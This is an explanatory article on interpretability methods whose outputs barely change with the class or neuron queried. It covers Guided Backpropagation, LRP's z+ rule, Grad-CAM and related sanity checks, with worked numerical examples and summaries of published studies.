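# Interpretability outputs that do not depend on the question asked

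## What does it mean for an interpretability output to depend on the question?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules inside the network as millions or billions of numbers, and people learn almost nothing from reading those numbers directly. So researchers build methods that turn the numbers into something usable, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a ranked list of training examples, or a sentence in English.

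Almost every interpretability method needs a question before it can run. Someone has to choose the class, word, part of the network or property that the explanation will be about. Some methods return nearly the same output whatever the choice. That output may still contain information about the input, but it is not an answer to the question.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran a photograph of a cat and a dog through an image classifier and drew heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly counted towards "tiger cat" and towards "boxer", a breed of dog. Under a method called Guided Backpropagation, the two heatmaps are nearly identical. Someone who saw only the "tiger cat" heatmap would see the cat highlighted and have no reason to doubt it. The "boxer" heatmap shows that the method highlights the cat even when the class is "boxer". *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz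 and Landgraf, 2020) gives a starker example, made with a different method. It compares heatmaps of one image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel", both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of their difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences at each pixel, was 0.000371.

### Inside a network

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products, and usually replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer outputs for one position in the input. A position is a patch of the image in a vision network and a token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model.

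A neuron is a single coordinate of that vector, and a direction is any vector in the same space. Multiplying an activation by a direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives one number for how far the activation points that way. Researchers often hope that a direction stands for a concept, such as "fur" or "past tense", but they have to check whether it does.

The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class or each possible next token. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If S(c) is the logit of class c, the probability of c is exp(S(c)) divided by the sum of exp(S(k)) over all classes k. Selvaraju and colleagues explain the logit, while the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either the logit or the probability. The choice can matter, for example in a classifier with only two classes. There,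 the probability of "cat" is one minus the probability of "dog", so a change to any pixel that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A gradient heatmap of those probabilities that shows only the size of each effect, not its sign, is therefore identical for both classes.

### Where the question goes in

Attribution scores each part of the input, or each training example, by how much it contributed to a chosen output. When the parts are pixels, the scores make a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The question is the chosen output, which can be a class, a token, or the network's error on one test example.

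The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast S(c) changes as one pixel changes slightly. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank baseline to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real image and the baseline. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says these methods estimate local sensitivity at a given input, or a contribution relative to a baseline that the analyst picks. The class c appears in all of these formulas, but changing it may not visibly change the attribution map.

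A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. The question is which property to read, and the labels in the training data determine this before anyone applies the probe to a new input. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on successive layers of two image networks and found that classes generally become easier to separate in deeper layers.

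Feature visualization produces an image, or a set of examples, meant to show what a neuron or direction responds to. The question specifies the neuron or direction and need not include an input. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that such synthesized images describe a model overall, not its prediction for one picture.

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The kind introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a question in ordinary English, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats as an input separate from the activations. Other verbalizers take no question, so the activation is the only input that can vary. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into a description and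 another to turn the description back into an activation.

### A definition

Write an interpretability method as a function E(f, x, q). Here f is the model, x is the input, and q is the query, meaning whatever the user asks about: a class, an output token, a neuron, a direction, a test example or a question in words. The query sensitivity of the method, for two queries q1 and q2, is the distance

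d( E(f, x, q1), E(f, x, q2) )

with the same f and the same x on both sides. A heatmap method is class-insensitive when this distance is close to zero for different classes on one image.

Published notation often omits the question, q. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define an explanation as a map from inputs to objects of the same shape, with neither the model nor the class in the formula. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write a function of the image, the model and the method's settings, and treat the target class as part of the model. Nielsen and colleagues do include the class, as a superscript. Leaving q out is not a mistake, but people seldom remember to vary something their notation omits.

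Two questions can share a correct answer, so a distance of zero is not always a fault. A large distance is not much of a merit, because a program could produce one without ever using f. If it outlined whichever animal the user named, its output would move from the cat to the dog on request but reveal nothing about the classifier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) accordingly treats its own version of the score as a sanity check on whether an explanation is specific to its target, not as a measure of faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what the model computes.

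One can also measure where the explanation changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) does this with a score called target sensitivity, using images that share some parts with one class and other parts with another. The score is how often the parts specific to a class receive more importance when the explanation is for that class than when it is for the other class. The paper measures stability and noise separately.

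### Everything else that can vary

Hold q fixed, and the output can still move because something else did.

An interpretability output can change with the input. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found alterations to an image that a person cannot see and that keep the predicted class the same, but that greatly change the heatmap. They found them for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. This could mislead a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy.

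An interpretability output can also change with the method's settings. Bansal and colleagues used four methods to explain a single prediction, "match stick", changing one setting at a time (the random seed, the size of an occluding patch, the radius of a blur or the number of noisy samples). All twelve heatmaps differed. One method, LIME, hides random sets of image regions and scores each region by how the prediction changes, so changing only the seed changes the heatmap.

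Users want these sensitivities to be low, whereas query sensitivity should usually be high. But these sensitivities can make query sensitivity harder to measure. If two LIME runs for "cat" differ because of the seed, a difference between a "cat" run and a "dog" run is weak evidence of query sensitivity unless it exceeds the difference between the two "cat" runs.

That leaves the weights of f, where the best-known test in the field comes from.

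### The weight-randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the cascading version, they started at the logits and worked down towards the input until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, the largest network. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

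Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, did not. On an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the Guided Backpropagation map from a trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with entirely random weights. The failed methods' heatmaps closely resembled the output of a classical edge detector, which involves no model or training.

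Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave intermediate results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because these methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird. The change was apparent only when the maps kept the signs of their values, in which case the correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

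Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. When they randomized the last layer in their own run, the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change, so the main finding about that method holds, but more narrowly.

### Why this is not a change of query

The randomization test, whose interpretation later researchers dispute, compares E(f, x, q) with E(f′, x, q), where f′ is the scrambled network. The query q should stay the same, but it can change by accident. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses a network that predicts the decade from a temperature map, and notes that noise in the weights may change the predicted decade. Anyone who always explains the predicted class then changes both f and q. The guide presents the randomization test alongside the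 Random Logit test of Sixt and colleagues, which keeps the map and the network fixed and changes only the decade being explained.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence that a method will pass a change of query. Consider a method that returns the gradient of the sum of all logits, whichever class the user names. It would pass the weight test because it depends on every layer's weights, but its query sensitivity is exactly zero. Grad-CAM is a less artificial example. It passed the weight test in 2018, but *CASE* (2025) shows nearly identical Grad-CAM maps for a network's top two labels on the same image.

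If heatmaps for an ordinary classifier do not depend at all on the weights of the last layer, they cannot depend on which class is asked about. Those weights are the only place where "cat" and "dog" differ, because each logit comes from its own row of weights applied to the same activation. Swapping the two rows makes the calculation for "dog" what the calculation for "cat" used to be. By assumption the swap changes no heatmap, so the "cat" and "dog" heatmaps must already have been equal. Results for Guided Backpropagation fit this argument well. Rebuffi and colleagues compared its maps for the most likely and least likely classes over 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found correlations close to 1 at every layer.

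The argument holds only if the output does not depend on the question even weakly. Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test, but Selvaraju and colleagues say it distinguishes between classes, and their studies with human viewers support that. Both results can be right if the similarity scores stayed high while the part of the map that separates the classes moved, or the bug may explain some of the discrepancy.

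### Four ways to measure "the same"

The definition above needs a distance, which researchers usually get by measuring similarity and treating high similarity as low distance. Four similarity measures are relevant here.

The cosine similarity of two maps, treated as vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so the overall scale of each map doesn't affect it. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

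Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank, from highest to lowest, then correlates the ranks. It also runs from −1 to 1.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over two images, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within each window, and averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical images.

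Suppose an image has six pixels in a row, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a method returns the map A = (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) for "cat" and B = (4, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0) for "dog". The dot product of A and B is 16 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 29, and each vector has length √30, so their cosine similarity is 29/30, or 0.97. The top two pixels are the first and second in A but the first and third in B, so the top-2 overlap is one half. The top three pixels are the same in both maps, so the top-3 overlap is complete. If the method instead returned C = (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4) for "dog", the dot product with A would be 4, the cosine similarity 0.13, and the top-2 overlap zero.

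| Maps compared | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.13 | −0.97 | 0 |
| A and C, with 5 added to every pixel | 0.91 | −0.97 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying case. A constant background unrelated to either animal raises the cosine similarity to 0.91, even though the method correctly moves its highest scores from the cat to the dog. Rank correlation and top-k overlap do not change.

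Ignoring the sign of a correlation can also mislead. The score in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between two maps, and lower is better. The correlation between A and C is −0.95, so the score would be 0.95, and a method that separated the animals perfectly would appear unable to tell them apart. The effect should be weaker in real images, which have thousands of pixels and plenty of background, but negative and positive correlations are still different findings, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

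SSIM needs more than six pixels, and its values are hard to interpret without a reference point. Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient maps with pure noise and got an average SSIM of 0.0003. Two heatmaps of the same photograph have more in common, because both tend to follow its contours. When Sixt and colleagues switched from the true class to a random one, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for class-insensitive methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for methods whose maps did change.

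## Why do some heatmaps ignore the class or neuron they are asked about?

Most class-insensitive heatmaps come from modified backpropagation methods. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient by working down from the chosen logit to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's weights. In a deep network the result looks like noise to people, so researchers changed the arithmetic to get cleaner pictures. Several of those changes also removed most of the class's influence on the map. Some methods discard negative signals at each ReLU, which turns the map into a partial copy of the photograph. Others pass scores down only along positive contributions, so the map approaches one fixed pattern per photograph, whichever class was chosen.

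### Three ways back through a ReLU

Let y be the input to a ReLU, and let R be the signal that reaches the ReLU from the layer above during the backward pass. A positive R means that increasing this neuron's output would raise the chosen logit, and a negative R means that it would lower it. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on only if y was positive. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to visualize neurons, ignores y and passes R on only if R itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

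| ReLU input y | Signal R from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap loses information about the class in the second row. A classifier distinguishes "cat" from "dog" partly through neurons that count against one of them, and only the gradient carries that negative evidence down to the pixels.

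The signal also passes back through max-pooling layers, which keep the largest number in each small window, and it goes to the position that supplied that number. A backward pass therefore depends on both the chosen class or neuron, where it starts, and a record of the forward pass. This record consists of the ReLU masks (which ReLUs were on) and the pooling switches (which position supplied the largest number in each window), and it is the same for a given photograph whichever class or neuron is chosen.

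### Changing only the neuron

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested whether the picture is determined by the record from the forward pass or by where the backward pass starts. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and kept the record fixed while starting the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another random neuron, and from a random mixture of all the neurons with non-negative weights. The pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started in the last layer, where each neuron is a class. This held for DeconvNet, for a method with the same two conditions as Guided Backpropagation, and even for the plain gradient.

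The record contains a great deal of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output and the record's masks, switches, or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. They compare the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which determines where the edges in a picture are. A picture is still recognizable if someone scrambles the amplitudes but keeps the phases.

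Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for images that strongly excite a neuron, then applied DeconvNet to those images. Because the search alone makes the images typical of the neuron, the resulting pictures would look specific to it even if the backward pass contributed nothing.

The result for the plain gradient is harder to reconcile with later work. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that gradient maps change greatly from class to class in VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights. Both findings can be right. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, and their gradient maps highlighted the same foreground object whichever neuron they chose. A pixel-by-pixel distance also picks up changes of sign and grain inside that object that a viewer would overlook. In that case the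 gradient does have query sensitivity, but much of it is in a form people can't use.

### Why the photograph comes back

Nie and colleagues explain the copying with a small network that they can analyse exactly. It has one convolutional layer, in which each filter looks at one small patch of the image at a time, then a ReLU, then a layer of weights leading to the logits. All the weights are random, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For a patch u and a class c, Guided Backpropagation computes the sum over filters i of

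max(0, V(i,c)) · w(i) · [w(i)·u > 0]

Here w(i) is the filter, V(i,c) is the weight from its output at that patch to the logit of c, and the bracket is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if not.

The bracket keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, which are those with a positive dot product with it. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond. Their second coordinates cancel, so their sum is (2, 0), which points exactly along the patch. With a large set of random filters, the sum of those that respond also points along the patch, whichever patch is chosen.

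The class enters only through max(0, V(i,c)), which gives each filter a different weight for each class. But none of these weights is negative, and they have nothing to do with which way a filter points. With enough filters the differences average out, and every class gets the same sum. Put all the patches back in place and the photograph reappears, whichever logit the user chose. (The sum keeps a patch's pattern but loses its contrast, so faint texture comes back about as strongly as bold texture.)

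Both conditions at the ReLU are necessary. Without the one on R, the weights V(i,c) are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel instead of adding up to the patch. What remains is noise, which is what the gradient gives in this network. Without the one on y, the sum includes the filters that point away from the patch, and again only noise is left. That is DeconvNet.

Small filters matter too, because the number of filters needed grows with their size. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes the whole image as input, which is 150,528 numbers at the usual size. Nie and colleagues got only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even after they shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden neurons, the copy was worse than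 the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

### From random networks to trained ones

Nobody uses random networks to classify anything, so the question is how much of this carries over.

Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave like Guided Backpropagation. The winner of a pooling window is usually a neuron with positive output, so the switches, which record the winners, have mostly the same effect as the ReLU mask that DeconvNet lacks. The match is imperfect because some windows have a winner but no positive output, and others have several positive outputs but keep only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures. Adding layers changes little, because the signal reaching the first layer of a deeper random network is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

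The theory is much less rigorous for trained weights. Nie and colleagues compared the weights entering two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that all neurons in that layer send back nearly the same image, and that any positive mixture of them does too. That doesn't follow, because two neurons can have the same histogram with their weights in a different order.

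In their experiments, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. As they added trained convolutional layers, the Guided Backpropagation map lost more and more of the plain background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, using trained instead of random weights in the fully connected layers above them barely changed the map. So training affects the map by filtering out patches without edges or other learned patterns, but the filter is the same for every class.

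They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two logits at random for each, and measured the distance between the maps for those logits. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or Guided Backpropagation. This was also true in an untrained network, which has learned nothing about any class, so a large distance shows that the map depends on the logit but doesn't show that the map is correct. In another test, a change too small to notice made VGG-16 classify a panda as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed.

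### Dividing up a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also loses information about the class, but in a different way. It treats the chosen logit's value as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons below, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Each neuron passes its relevance to its inputs according to their contributions, where a contribution is the input's activation times the connecting weight.

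In the basic rule, LRP-z, an input's share is its contribution divided by the sum of all the contributions. The LRP-αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It gives the positive ones α times the relevance and the negative ones −β times the relevance, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions altogether, which gives the z+ rule. All of these conserve relevance, meaning that the shares add up to what the neuron had. Here is how a neuron with relevance 1 divides it among three inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −3:

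| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| z+ (LRP-α1β0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

LRP-z gives large scores with opposite signs whenever the contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by a small number. LRP-ε limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, still consider dividing by small numbers the main drawback of current LRP methods, and propose a rule that avoids it nearly everywhere.

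The z+ rule avoids this problem, which helps explain its popularity. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives a mathematical derivation in which relevance is non-negative at every layer by design. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a relatively shallow classifier, while LRP-α1β0 (the z+ rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. People with deeper networks therefore had a good reason to choose the z+ rule, even though depth makes its heatmaps stop depending on the class.

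### What a product of positive matrices does

Sixt and colleagues argue that, for a given photograph, the z+ rule at each layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix Z whose entries are all zero or positive. The heatmap is Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙv, where v is a vector with the chosen class's logit in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The class appears only in v, the last factor in the product.

Take a network with two classes and two neurons in each layer, and let every layer have the matrix

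A = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

After one layer, the first column is the map for the first class and the second column is the map for the second. Each further multiplication by A gives the maps after one more layer.

| Layers | Map for first class | Map for second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

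Multiplying by A leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged and shrinks (1, −1) to a fifth of its length. The two classes have the same (1, 1) component and differ only in their (1, −1) component, so each layer removes four fifths of the difference. After ten layers the maps differ by about 0.0000001 at each pixel, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

Now change one sign:

B = [[0.6, −0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

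The columns of B are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. B rotates every vector by the same angle and shrinks it by the same factor, so the columns stay at right angles however many layers there are. This is a best case, because other matrices with some negative entries can still pull vectors together, although they don't have to.

A non-negative matrix sends every non-negative vector into the cone between its own columns, and each further matrix in the chain generally narrows the cone. Sixt and colleagues prove that if the matrices in such a chain approach a limit, and no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are at right angles, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector. People rescale heatmaps before looking at them, which removes the remaining difference in scale. The condition about right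 angles excludes layers that never mix their inputs, such as the identity matrix.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) derives the same rule from a random walk down the network. The walk starts at the chosen class and steps to lower neurons with probability proportional to their positive contributions, and the heatmap shows where it is likely to go. If each step mixes the probabilities enough, the starting class has almost no effect on where a long walk ends up.

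How far the convergence gets has to be measured, because real networks have a limited number of layers and some layers mix more than others. A fully connected layer mixes all its inputs. A convolution with 1 × 1 filters mixes the channels at each location but not the locations themselves, so the convergence happens separately at each one. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters are somewhere in between.

### The measurements

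Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. They also used a six-layer network trained on small images. Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, replaces the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors. It then propagates both downwards and records their cosine similarity at every layer. If the similarity reaches 1, anything above the starting layer can affect only the map's scale and sign.

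The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation method tested except DeepLIFT and LRP-z, though LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. LRP-α2β1 also converged, despite its negative entries. The methods that converged were also the ones whose maps hardly changed when they were computed for a random class.

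DeepLIFT explains the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, as LRP-αβ does with contributions, but lets them mix at each linear layer, where a negative weight turns negative relevance into positive relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged, as their theory had predicted. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because they produced the failure by changing only the suspected cause.

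LRP-z avoids this problem because, in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the gradient times the input and so keeps all the signs. It also has the gradient's noise.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had proposed a different cause. They used the z+ rule in nearly every layer of three classifiers and found almost identical maps for the top three classes, and even for ten other classes explained together. They attributed this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, because relevance can only reach neurons that were active, and those are the same for every class. This is true, but it can't fully explain the result, because the gradient and LRP-z use the same masks and switches and their maps do change. The masks and switches limit where relevance can go, and the z+ rule also fixes how much goes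 to each place.

### Subtracting one map from another

If the maps for two classes share a large common part, an obvious fix is to subtract it. Gu and colleagues do this with contrastive LRP, which computes one map for the target class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero. The opposite is either all the other classes together or the target class with its last-layer weights negated. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, plain LRP highlighted both animals for both classes, while contrastive LRP highlighted the zebra for the zebra class and the elephant for the elephant class.

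In the three-layer example with A, subtracting the two maps and dropping the negatives leaves (0.008, 0) for the first class and (0, 0.008) for the second. Rescaled for display, these maps look perfectly separated. The difference is real information about the network, but it was only 0.8% of the original map, which the rescaled maps don't show. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the underlying convergence is still there.

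Excitation backpropagation also has a contrastive version. Zhang and colleagues subtract at the top layer and propagate the difference down. In exact arithmetic this gives the same result as subtracting two finished maps, but it avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers at the end. Sixt and colleagues agree that this raises class sensitivity, but expect that a network with more fully connected layers would lose that sensitivity again. The algebra supports this expectation, because once the common part is removed, the part that shrinks most slowly dominates, and with enough layers every class would get either that pattern or its reverse.

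In VGG-16, LRP maps seem to keep some information about the chosen neuron, at least when they start from a lower layer. Gu and colleagues tested eight neurons in the first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toy shop. Plain LRP gave almost the same map for all eight. The contrastive maps highlighted a lion, a gorilla, a monkey, a panda and other toys, and only two of the neurons shared a pattern. Starting from that layer skips the two fully connected layers above it, so this is an easier test than asking about classes.

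Their numerical test was less favorable to the contrastive versions of LRP. They covered the 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each map and measured how far the true class's activation fell. In VGG-16 it fell by 0.371 for plain LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 for Guided Backpropagation, which did best even though it ignores the class. The test measures only the true class's activation, so in a photograph of a single object, a map that highlights the object can do well without depending on the class.

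### Using different rules at different depths

LRP's developers acknowledge this problem in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). They write that LRP-αβ, applied to every layer, tends to mark similar features whatever class the user chooses. They recommend a composite that uses LRP-z or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, and sometimes a rule near the input that spreads relevance evenly.

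One test measured what fraction of the positive relevance falls inside a box drawn around the object. When a photograph contains several kinds of object, as many in the Pascal VOC collection do, this fraction also gives some evidence of whether the heatmap depends on the class it is asked about. ImageNet photographs are labelled with one class each.

| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
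| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.322 | 0.547 |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.710 |
| LRP-z in every layer | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.690 |

The composite scores clearly higher on Pascal VOC, where a method has to distinguish between objects. On ImageNet it scores slightly lower than the two class-insensitive methods, although it beats both on a version of the score that gives small objects more weight. The two collections also used different networks, so the differences between columns may not be due to the images alone. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if the composite restores some class sensitivity and single-object photographs hide it.

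How much class sensitivity the composite restores depends on the network. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the convergence starts later, at the first layer that uses LRP-αβ. The fully connected layers can brighten or darken whole regions of the map, but they can't change which details stand out within a region. So the composite can show that the cat is on the left, but not which parts of the cat mattered. The composite did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Just below that layer, an averaging step sends the same signal to all 49 locations of the last convolutional layer.

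A more radical fix is to replace the hand-written rules with learned weights. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) train a second set of weights for each layer to reconstruct the layer's input from the signal passed back to it, then use these weights for the backward pass. They report that the resulting maps are very sensitive to the class, unlike those of most modified backpropagation methods.

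### How LRP's developers replied

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by weight-randomization tests. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on these tests but are better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding the regions that matter to the network's prediction. They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and tracking how the prediction changed.

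They give two reasons for the disagreement. First, SSIM depends on how two maps vary together within each window, so a method that outputs pure noise scores as if it responded perfectly to the randomization. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. Strongly active regions also tend to stay influential under random weights.

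Both points partly apply to a change of class. An SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 between two classes is weak evidence for the gradient, because noise alone could produce it. Maps for different classes should also agree about pixels that the lower layers ignore. But noise can't explain an SSIM close to 1, and the lower layers don't ignore the pixels on a cat and a dog. The blurring test doesn't help either, for the same reason as the test by Gu and colleagues. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation, and would use the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does.

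The theory behind the z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition, is also disputed. It approximates each layer around a reference point called a root. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the roots are locally constant, the result is similar to gradient times input. If the roots may depend on the layer's input, the theory can justify any heatmap. The derivation therefore gives no reason to trust the z+ rule over another. Arras and colleagues had claimed in 2022 that these explanations don't suffer from the problems Sixt and colleagues reported. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that study and say it mainly shows how hard it is to evaluate explanations by experiment.

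### Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP is still in use, now mostly on transformers, the architecture behind language models. The usual version is AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024 with rules for attention layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to score tokens in models that handle images and text. The rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to AttnLRP because its rules include LRP-ε, which keeps negative contributions.

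Removing one known cause of insensitivity does not guarantee a good explanation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that existing LRP rules lose relevance if they ignore positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in a transformer. On a task that depends only on position, rules that assign no relevance to positions cannot give a faithful explanation for any output.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) brings back subtraction by applying AttnLRP to the difference between two logits, one for the wrong token that a language model produced and one for a plausible alternative. The stated reason is to remove computation that the two tokens share. Contrastive LRP uses the same idea, but here the signed rules have not already removed most of the difference. If the shared part is still large, a map for the wrong token alone will mostly show evidence that would have supported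 the alternative just as well.

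## Do Grad-CAM and transformer heatmaps tell one class from another?

Grad-CAM's backward pass usually goes only from the logit to the last convolutional layer, so it avoids the long chain of layers that removes class information from many LRP maps. Its maps for two classes can still be nearly identical, because they are weighted sums of the same feature maps. Some transformer heatmaps don't depend on the class at all, while others depend on it in much the same way as Grad-CAM. In models that answer questions about images, attention maps do change with the question, but they don't necessarily highlight the right region.

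### Where the class enters Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels. Each channel A(k) is a small grid of activations, with one value for each of Z locations in the image. For a class c, Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which is the gradient of the class's logit averaged over the grid:

α(k,c) = (1/Z) · Σ over locations i of ∂S(c)/∂A(k,i)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero, stretched to the size of the photograph:

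L(c) = max(0, Σ over k of α(k,c) · A(k))

The class appears only in the weights. The channels come from the forward pass and are the same whichever class the user chooses.

In a simple example, a photograph has two locations, one with a cat and one with a dog, and a layer has three channels. One channel responds only to the cat, (1, 0), one only to the dog, (0, 1), and one to fur, (3, 1). If the channel weights are 1, 0 and 2 for "cat" and 0, 1 and 2 for "dog", the weighted sums give the maps (7, 2) and (6, 3). Both maps peak on the cat, even though the network has a channel just for dogs.

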